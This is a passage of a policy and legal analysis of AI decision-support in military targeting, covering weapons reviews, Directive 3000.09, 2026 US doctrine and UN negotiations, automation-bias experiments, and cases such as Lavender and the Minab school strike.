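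Buchan's reading is closer to the text, because the stages that Article 36 lists, from study to adoption, are normally over once a system is in service. His rule also saves work for legal offices that may be very small. But it seems to leave out a case that the ICRC covered in 2006, when it recommended another review if new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance, even after procurement. Suppose an army approved the screening system because it believed the system wrongly flagged 1% of the objects that aren't lawful targets, and the figure in the field turns out to be 5%. The ICRC's rule is better here, because the reason for approving the system has gone even though the software hasn't changed. Even if Article 36 did not require another review, an army that knew about the error and carried on as before would have trouble showing that it was taking feasible precautions.

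The two approaches are easier to compare if one applies them to particular changes.

**The vendor replaces the model.** Under the Australian approach, the people monitoring the system would have the new model tested before analysts relied on it. Under Buchan's, the vendor could argue that the replacement is like the lighter drone because it does the same job, but that comparison is weak because the old test results concern a different model. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but more of the worst ones, such as mistaking ambulances for troop carriers. A replacement should therefore count as a material change. If the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven with another company's model, officers might see much the same screen, but tests of Claude would be little help in judging the new model.

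Minor updates are harder to handle because a vendor may issue them weekly. The reviewer could decide in advance which tests an update has to pass, and repeat the review only if an update fails one.

**The army adds a new data feed.** Adding a second satellite of the same type is similar to the lighter drone case. Adding location data from mobile phones might lead the software to flag people as well as vehicles. That would change its function, and privacy law might apply, so both approaches would require a review. A cheaper camera with blurrier images would leave the software's function unchanged, so Buchan's test might not require a review. Monitoring in service should reveal the loss of accuracy, though perhaps only after some wrong flags had led to strikes.

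**The army moves to a new theatre of war.** The software may stay the same, but suppose only 10 of every 10,000 objects in the new region are lawful targets, instead of 100. If the software still finds all of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, analysts receive about 100 wrong flags and 10 right ones. The software's precision has fallen from about 50% to 9%, although it is no worse at telling a launcher from a truck.

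A functional review would cover the move, because it examines the system in each setting where the force plans to use it. Buchan's rule might not, since nobody has modified the system. However, if the original approval was limited to the first region, the army needs fresh permission to use the system elsewhere, regardless of how "new" is defined. Well-drafted conditions can therefore serve much of the purpose of continuous review, even for a government that accepts Buchan's reading of the law.

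Changes in how people use the software are probably the easiest to miss. Assaad and Dorsey report that Maven's operators turned a video-analysis tool into a targeting tool by experimenting with it. They call this "intention creep". Both approaches would require a new review because the function changed, but there was no purchase or upgrade to alert the lawyers.

Someone must be responsible for noticing when a system has changed enough to need another review. Cyber Daily reports that Australian defence policy on AI requires staff to document the handover whenever the officer accountable for a system changes, for example when the system moves from acquisition into service. The ICRC blog post also raises the question of whether reviewers can set thresholds for switching a system off or reviewing it again. Thresholds are useful because an officer in the field can apply them without deciding what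 counts as a material change.

### A conditional approval for the screening system

A reviewer doesn't have to reject the screening system over its 99 wrong flags a day. The system narrows 10,000 objects to 199, and if analysts check every flag properly, the wrong ones only waste time. Officers can lawfully use the flags to decide what to examine, but they can't lawfully attack an object just because the system flagged it.

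Suppose that the army has tested version 4 of the software on vehicles, in one desert region, in daylight and with two types of sensor. A conditional approval could read:

- Analysts may use version 4 to look for missile launchers in the tested region, in daylight and with the tested sensors. They may not use it to identify people.
- Nobody may nominate a target because of a flag alone. An analyst must first confirm it using evidence that does not come from the flagged image.
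- The screen must show that about half of all flags are wrong.
- An analyst must spend at least 15 minutes on a flag before confirming it. Flags that nobody has time to check expire.
- The unit must record each flag, the evidence the analyst saw, the decision and who made it.
- Each week, staff must compare a random sample of flags with later evidence. If more than 60% are wrong, the unit must stop using the system and tell the reviewer.
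- The unit must obtain a new approval before it uses another model, type of sensor or category of target, or moves to another region.

The 15-minute rule determines how many people the unit needs. Checking 199 flags would take almost 50 hours, which requires seven analysts working eight-hour shifts. Two analysts would have less than five minutes per flag if they checked them all, so under this approval they would have to let most flags expire. These figures are invented, and a real reviewer would need trials to find out how long a proper check takes and how many wrong flags analysts catch. But the example shows why the reviewer has to approve the unit's staffing and procedures along with the software.

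A commander might reasonably object that a launcher about to fire could do so in less than 15 minutes. The reviewer could allow a faster check when a second sensor shows the crew preparing to launch, provided a senior officer consents. Writing that exception into the approval is better than leaving a tired operator to invent one during an attack.

The recording rule would help investigators after a mistaken strike. The ICRC blog post suggests that they, and if necessary a court, should be able to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs and who used it. Without such records, they might never learn whether the mistake came from the software or the analyst.

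### Information from contractors, and secrecy

A state that buys a system must review it itself. The ICRC's 2006 guide rules out relying on the seller's view that a weapon is lawful, or on another government's evaluation. According to Buchan, Britain reviews equipment even if another country's forces have already reviewed it and use it. A seller has an interest in a favourable result, and the buyer may plan to combine the product with weapons or data that the seller never considered.

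AI is difficult to review independently. An army can run its own tests on a model, but often only the developer knows what the training data contained. The buyer also has much less leverage after signing the contract. The ICRC advises buyers to obtain all relevant information before the purchase, and Assaad and Dorsey want governments to demand proof of legal compliance as a condition of procurement.

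When one company's model runs inside another's platform, as Claude has inside Palantir's, the buyer may need commitments from both companies. These would include advance notice of model changes, the right to run its own tests and the right to keep the approved version until a new review is complete. Without that last right, a routine update could invalidate the approval, though a vendor may dislike maintaining an old version for one customer.

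Outsiders usually can't check these reviews. Buchan accepts that governments have legitimate security reasons for keeping them secret, but notes that secrecy can make reviews uneven and leads people to doubt that they are rigorous. According to the ICRC, Article 84 of the Protocol at least requires parties to share their review procedures with one another.

Australia has convened expert meetings to encourage more openness. The first, in 2023, concluded that transparency and information-sharing were key to making legal reviews universal, according to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that government experts presented their national practices at the third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025. Such exchanges may help other governments set up reviews, but they don't let anyone check whether a particular approval was justified.

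A government can keep a system's test results secret and still release the conditions of its approval to the people who must follow them. Buchan cites participants in the 2023 meeting who wanted users and their legal advisers to understand these conditions. For example, if reviewers approved a system only for daylight use, an analyst working at night must be cleared to read that limit in order to follow it.

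## What human judgement is required when AI proposes the target?

No treaty and no public American policy expressly requires a person to examine each target that software proposes. The main American rule on human judgement applies to weapons and excludes most software that only recommends targets. Governments also disagree about how much judgement the law of war itself demands. In the hypothetical approval for the screening system, the conditions specified when an analyst could use the software and required her to check every flag against other evidence. Another reviewer could have left out the requirement to check.

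Human judgement means a person's own assessment of whether force is lawful and right in the case at hand, not just pressing a button. People can make that assessment at different times. Suppose software labels a truck under netting as a launcher. An officer could examine the evidence on that truck before anyone fires. He could instead let an armed drone proceed while he watches, ready to call it off. Or he could decide in the morning that drones may attack anything they identify as a launcher in a certain empty valley until noon. Most official wording allows all three, so a government can endorse human judgement without promising that a person will examine each target.

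### The standard in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. That requirement mainly concerns design, but other provisions cover what people do. Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement.

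The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate levels". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the setting. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to shoot the missiles down, while a commander planning to bomb a city warehouse may have days, and there may be people inside. A flexible standard lets the crew set its guns to fire automatically and still requires much more judgement from the commander. But it also makes a violation hard to prove. An official who wanted software to approve the warehouse strike could argue that the appropriate level is low because the enemy moves quickly.

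Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. According to Just Security, a natural reading is that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. That reading goes further than the text, which lets senior officials approve such weapons. The Pentagon has not said whether they have approved one.

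### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the machine selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets. Some autonomous systems are "operator-supervised", which means a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

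A missile fired at the truck would be semi-autonomous even if it steered itself for the last mile, because a person chose that truck. A drone sent to search the valley for launchers would be autonomous. If the officer could watch through the drone's camera and abort the attack, the drone would be operator-supervised but still autonomous.

The directive limits specific target groups to a particular set of objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the directive then allows the drones to hunt for the tanks one by one. Unless the drones can tell those tanks from others in the area, they are looking for a type of target, and the operator's original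 choice probably no longer covers the attack.

A weapon's class can also depend on how a force uses it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who monitors the drone and may intervene. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack, which puts the person "in the loop". The drone could therefore move from one class to the other without hardware changes.

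### Testing and senior approval

Every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must undergo realistic tests against an adaptive enemy. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources. After a weapon passes its first operational tests, the service that owns it must watch for changes in the design or operating environment that call for more testing.

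The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. It also requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the aims of the mission. Some qualification like this is necessary because an army could otherwise minimise risk by never firing. The directive leaves officials to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

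Autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the weapon and its training allow appropriate human judgement, that someone will monitor changes in its data and use, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

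A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. This rule covers an army that takes unchanged software to a new theatre of war, a case that Buchan's test for "new" weapons might miss.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can't tell how strict it is in practice. Nine months after the revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found the Pentagon unwilling to discuss the review process.

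### Why the directive leaves out most decision support

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". For software like Maven, this exclusion matters more than any of the directive's provisions on judgement.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that resemble Maven's, namely identifying potential targets, "cuing" them to operators and prioritising the ones selected, but it covers only weapon systems that perform them. The directive takes the meaning of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines it as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to function on their own. Unlike the radar of an air-defence battery, Maven fits that description poorly, because the missiles don't depend on it.

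The directive therefore requires realistic testing, clear controls and certified operators for target-ranking software inside an air-defence battery. It requires none of these for software that ranks targets on a map at headquarters, although that software may influence strikes across a whole theatre.

Other rules still apply at headquarters. Commanders have to obey the law of war whatever software they use. The wording of the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the directive reproduces, also covers Maven. The principles require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI, and require tests of AI within "explicit, well-defined uses". But they are a single page of general commitments, and don't require the certifications or approvals that the directive does.

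If the directive were extended to Maven, the system would count as semi-autonomous as long as a person selects each target, so it would not need the senior review. It would have to meet the directive's requirements on testing, controls and training, which are probably more useful than the review. Some members of Congress have proposed bills that would extend the directive in this way.

The Pentagon made a similar distinction in September 2026, when Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of equipment against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete reviews of such weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, while equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. The memo concerns only defence against drones, but it is recent evidence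 that the Pentagon bases the amount of scrutiny on whether something is a weapon, with little regard for how much people rely on its output.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The directive does not cover most decision support, so readers might expect the Pentagon's targeting doctrine to explain what a person must do with a machine's recommendation. The Joint Staff revised that doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but not public, so outsiders know about it from a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished in June.

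The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with people initiating actions. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. With human monitoring, the AI would start the attack on the truck, and an officer would watch and decide whether to stop it. If he were distracted, the attack would go ahead, whereas under current practice it would not start.

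The Joint Staff also warns in the doctrine that forces must take care to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and adds in an appendix that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whichever tool they use. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but, according to Bloomberg, does not provide them.

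It also gives AI a role in checking targets by comparing data from several platforms to confirm that the information is true, which could help people judge. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that automatically comparing the target list with public sites such as Google Maps might flag anomalies for a person to examine, such as a school listed as a barracks.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present and made no promise about the future, which is the chapter's subject, so the reply doesn't contradict the doctrine. The official also did not define "critical operational decisions", which leaves open whether finding and nominating a target is one of them.

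The word "select" is also ambiguous, because it can mean choosing from targets that an AI proposed. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If officers chose from what the model found, the Pentagon can truthfully say that people selected every target. It is unknown how much the officers examined before choosing.

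### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. The new memorandum contains no rule on human judgement over the use of force. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year after that. IANS reported that the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September.

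Under the memorandum's aims for the update, the Pentagon is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. None of these aims implies that a person examines each target. A drone that attacks launchers in the valley until noon respects the chain of command if an authorised officer gave the order. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to watching an attack than to approving it.

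The memorandum holds commanders responsible "at every level of command" for obligations on civil liberties and privacy, but not for those under the law of war. It also orders a classified annex on sensitive issues, which may contain rules on the use of force that the public can't see.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights. It is too early to say whether the memorandum removes any guardrail on the use of force, because that depends mostly on what the Pentagon writes in the new directive.

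### Should the new directive change the definitions?

Just Security recommends that the Pentagon keep its three classes of weapon but define them more precisely. It says the Pentagon should explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and decide where to put AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, which the present definitions don't clearly cover. The argument for keeping the classes is that soldiers, companies and diplomats already use them, and replacing them would add another vocabulary to a debate that already has too many. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

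CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, expanding the definition of a weapon system to include the software itself that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The advantage is that the definition would then cover the part of the system that makes the decision. When several drones take their targets from one program, a mistake in that program affects all of them, and testing each drone separately may not reveal it.

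The drawback is that almost anything that informs an attack could count as a weapon, which is already a problem with the definition of a means of warfare. CSIS's description fits software that decides when to strike better than it fits a program that shows an analyst a yellow box. The Pentagon could avoid the argument by leaving the definition of a weapon alone and applying the directive's requirements for testing, controls and training to any software that nominates targets. Officials would then only have to establish whether a program nominates targets, which is easier than establishing whether it is a weapon.

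### Allied formulas and "meaningful human control"

America's allies leave commanders similar freedom. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, a person may provide this by setting the weapon's limits beforehand instead of supervising it live. NATO's 2021 principles on AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the same words as the Pentagon's AI principles. NATO's principles apply to all AI, including decision support, but don't specify what a person must check.

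In 2019 Australia told the UN talks that its approach was a "system of control", in which control comes from many measures, including design, legal review, training, rules of engagement and assessment after the attack. This approach suits decision support fairly well, because the analyst's check is only one of several places where people can catch a mistake. The risk is that each office assumes another has caught the mistake.

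Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which they intend to be stricter than the American standard. The British group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and on those that target people. Just Security considers "meaningful" as ambiguous as "appropriate". Both words are ambiguous, but the two phrases require an officer to justify different things. An officer who approves a target in five seconds could claim that this was appropriate under the circumstances, but he would have more trouble claiming that it gave him meaningful control.

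According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons. The ban on targeting people would apply regardless of the weapon's accuracy. But none of these proposals would prohibit a system like Lavender, as long as a person approves each name.

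### The UN talks in 2026

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. According to a Washington Post report summarised by IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the draft on the last day, and removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" and a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The Post relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen.

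The deleted requirement would have come closest to an international rule that a person must look at the truck. The experts did keep a statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Kommersant's *WP*, a Russian newspaper's account of the same report, therefore overstates the change with its headline that the two countries removed the requirement of human control over military AI.

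The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules, while the United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

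Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", as WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The result probably has some value for supporters of a treaty, because the group is now tasked with producing an instrument, but it creates no new duties in the meantime.

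On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries, including China, abstained. The vote took place in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, whose texts go to the full Assembly for a second vote. The ICRC's statement reports this correctly, but some newspaper articles, including *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), describe the resolution as a decision of the General Assembly.

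The numbers have hardly changed since 2023, when the committee approved its first resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* does not list the United States among the countries that opposed that text or abstained. But the earlier resolution mainly asked for a report on states' views, so the votes don't measure support for the same thing.

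Decision support comes up more naturally in a separate UN discussion of military AI in general. In 2025, the full Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on that subject, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States and Russia again voted no. On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9 for a text that called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain and France joined the United States in opposing it. These resolutions don't bind states.

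### Does the law require judgement or only lawful results?

All these governments accept that attacks must be lawful, but they disagree about whether an attack can be lawful when nobody has judged the particular target.

The wording of the existing rules supports the view that a person must judge the target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded. Both assume that a person thinks about the case. Software that labels a truck has not weighed the military advantage of destroying it against the lives of the family parked next to it. Anews reports that the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such assessments and is concerned about accountability. If nobody judged the target, investigators may struggle to find anyone at fault.

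After the 2023 vote, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill. The committee also heard that even if an algorithm could determine what is legal, it could never determine what is ethical. No amount of testing would answer this objection. It is a moral reason to write a new rule, but it doesn't establish that the law already contains one.

However, none of the rules expressly requires a person to look at each target. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself, without an operator inspecting each one first. The duty of precaution can even favour letting the software work alone. If analysts wrongly approved ten targets in every hundred and the software alone wrongly approved five, requiring the analysts would double the number of wrongful attacks. According to Kommersant, Russia considers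 existing humanitarian law sufficient and opposes a binding instrument.

If lawful results are what counts, however, reliability ought to matter most, so it is strange that the two countries most opposed to a rule on human review also removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" from the Geneva text. They may think that existing law already implies both, or they may not want a standard that others could hold them to. Either way, a government that defends acting on software's output by citing good results needs to show that the results are good.

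The two positions are closer than they look, because the Geneva text that the United States and Russia accepted requires human judgement. They still differ on whether a person can exercise that judgement in advance. A person probably can in some cases, such as a launcher in an empty valley. The launcher is a military object by its nature, and if the valley is in fact empty, the officer's morning decision is likely to remain sound until noon. An early decision doesn't work for a warehouse, which is a lawful target only while the enemy uses it in a certain way, or for a man the software flagged because of his phone calls, who may be surrendering. The lawfulness of those attacks depends on facts the officer can't know in the morning, so the law is best read as requiring a person to judge each attack.

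With decision support, a person formally makes every decision, but this doesn't by itself satisfy either side. Suppose an officer approves all 199 of the screening system's flags without looking at them. Those who require human judgement would object that he hasn't exercised any. Those who care only about results would have to justify the attacks by the software's precision alone, and half of its flags are wrong.

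## Does human approval catch the machine's errors?

If the officer examined the 199 flags instead of approving them all, he would presumably catch some of the 99 wrong ones. It is hard to say how many, because armed forces don't publish how often their reviewers catch mistakes. Judging by the public experiments and accidents, people reject most bad advice when they can see for themselves that it is wrong. They catch far fewer mistakes when the evidence they check contains the same mistake as the recommendation.

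### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this bias in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy.

Participants learned which features to look for and practised on five aircraft, with feedback. They then did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The experimenters described the teammate as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

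People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. If they are right, a one-hour briefing on AI could leave analysts more easily swayed than no briefing would, though the experimenters compared different people and didn't train anyone.

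Switching answers is a poor measure of automation bias, however, because a person who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The participants also had good reason to take advice, since they identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

A later experiment comes closer to measuring the failure that matters in targeting. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original civilian participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the civilians 9.0%.

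Those percentages make the reviewers look better than they were because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background. A commander who wants to know what happens when the machine makes a mistake needs these estimates.

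They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to interpret. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 520 rounds should have included it. The reported total is 516, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to switch and was not rejecting any advice.

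People sometimes reject correct output, with terrible results. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

If analysts followed wrong advice as rarely as the cadets did, they would approve about eight of the screening system's 99 wrong flags. Assuming they also approved all 100 right ones, the share of approved targets that were lawful would rise from about 50% to 93%. But there are two reasons to doubt that the cadets' result applies to analysts. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first. The cadets' picture also contained everything they needed to check the answer, which an image of a warehouse or a man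 with a phone often does not.

The AI advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, and a working system should do better. But greater accuracy could make the remaining errors harder for reviewers to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to look closely at the next one. Better software may still reduce the total number of mistakes, but a commander shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch the same share of them.

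Participants in these experiments did not use a working AI system; the "algorithm" was a description and a one-word verdict. A language model can give reasons for its recommendation and answer an analyst's objections. This might expose a weak case or make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, but an experiment on aircraft silhouettes can't show which.

### Do training and explanations help?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helps explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers adjusted for other differences.

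The cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters told them the adviser was well tested (8.5% of the time) than when they told them it was still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are accurate, but in this experiment they were unrelated to how often the advice was right. An army that tells its analysts that a system is extensively tested will probably get more approvals from them, even if nobody tested the system where they are using it.

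AI systems' explanations of their outputs have a mixed record. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs get users to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A paragraph on why a truck looks like a launcher may help an analyst, but it usually only restates the evidence behind the label.

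A simple way to encourage independent checking would be to hide the software's label until the analyst has recorded her own. The aircraft experiments did this, so their results may show how well reviewers perform when the procedure gives them some protection against being swayed by the software. Neither experiment compared this procedure with showing the label first, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Hiding the label would also take more time, and would be impractical for the first search through 10,000 objects. Analysts could do it for the 199 objects that the software flags, mixed with some that it did not flag so that an object's inclusion doesn't reveal its label.

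### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one a British Tornado, in separate accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn, drawing partly on a British Ministry of Defence summary, describe a combination of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe both contributed, and the units' established practice was to default to the automatic settings.

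The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. This made some sense for a weapon designed to stop a heavy missile attack, when a crew has seconds to act, but it means the crews were doing roughly what the army had taught them. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about decision support. If an army instructs people, through its procedures, to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, they argue, the organisation is at fault rather than a biased operator. Training like West Point's can't do much for an analyst who has been ordered to accept the output.

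### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known figures on human review come from an April 2024 investigation of Lavender by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Citing Israeli intelligence officers, they reported that the system was wrong about 10% of the time and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At those rates, one officer could review 1,000 names in less than six hours, and about 100 of them would be wrongly flagged. Checking the person's sex would catch a woman flagged by mistake but not a male civilian.

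The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorists, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. That requirement doesn't establish how long analysts spent on each target. The disputed account relies on a few officers' recollections, which don't establish what every unit did.

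Kahn and colleagues consider early reports that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect". They rely on a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. They make the point in a footnote without discussing the evidence, so the review time remains disputed.

But their explanation would not make the errors less serious. If a commander lowers the score at which a name goes on the list, the list gets longer and a larger share of it will usually be wrong, even with the same software and reviewers. An error rate of 10% is therefore meaningful only if the cut-off score is also given.

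Reviewers face another difficulty with Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets, because a building can stay in a database for years while its use changes. A reviewer may confirm that the building is the one on the list and still approve an unlawful attack.

### The Minab school strike

American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182.

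The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the Iran school strike. In October its officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although the work had been nearly complete for months. The causes were still not public on 22 November, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), in which the Russian regional news site 72news.ru summarized an article in The Atlantic. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

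The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By the time of the strike it had its own walls, entrances and playground. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The database still listed the site as military. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* reports that a preliminary inquiry in March had already traced the coordinates to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

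Commanders had a later chance to notice the problem. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts when intelligence needed rechecking, and that commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets before fixed sites like the school.

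The target also went through several human reviews, involving intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which one source called the information "obviously old". Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, and perhaps so many records carried an alert that officers stopped treating it as a reason to doubt any particular one.

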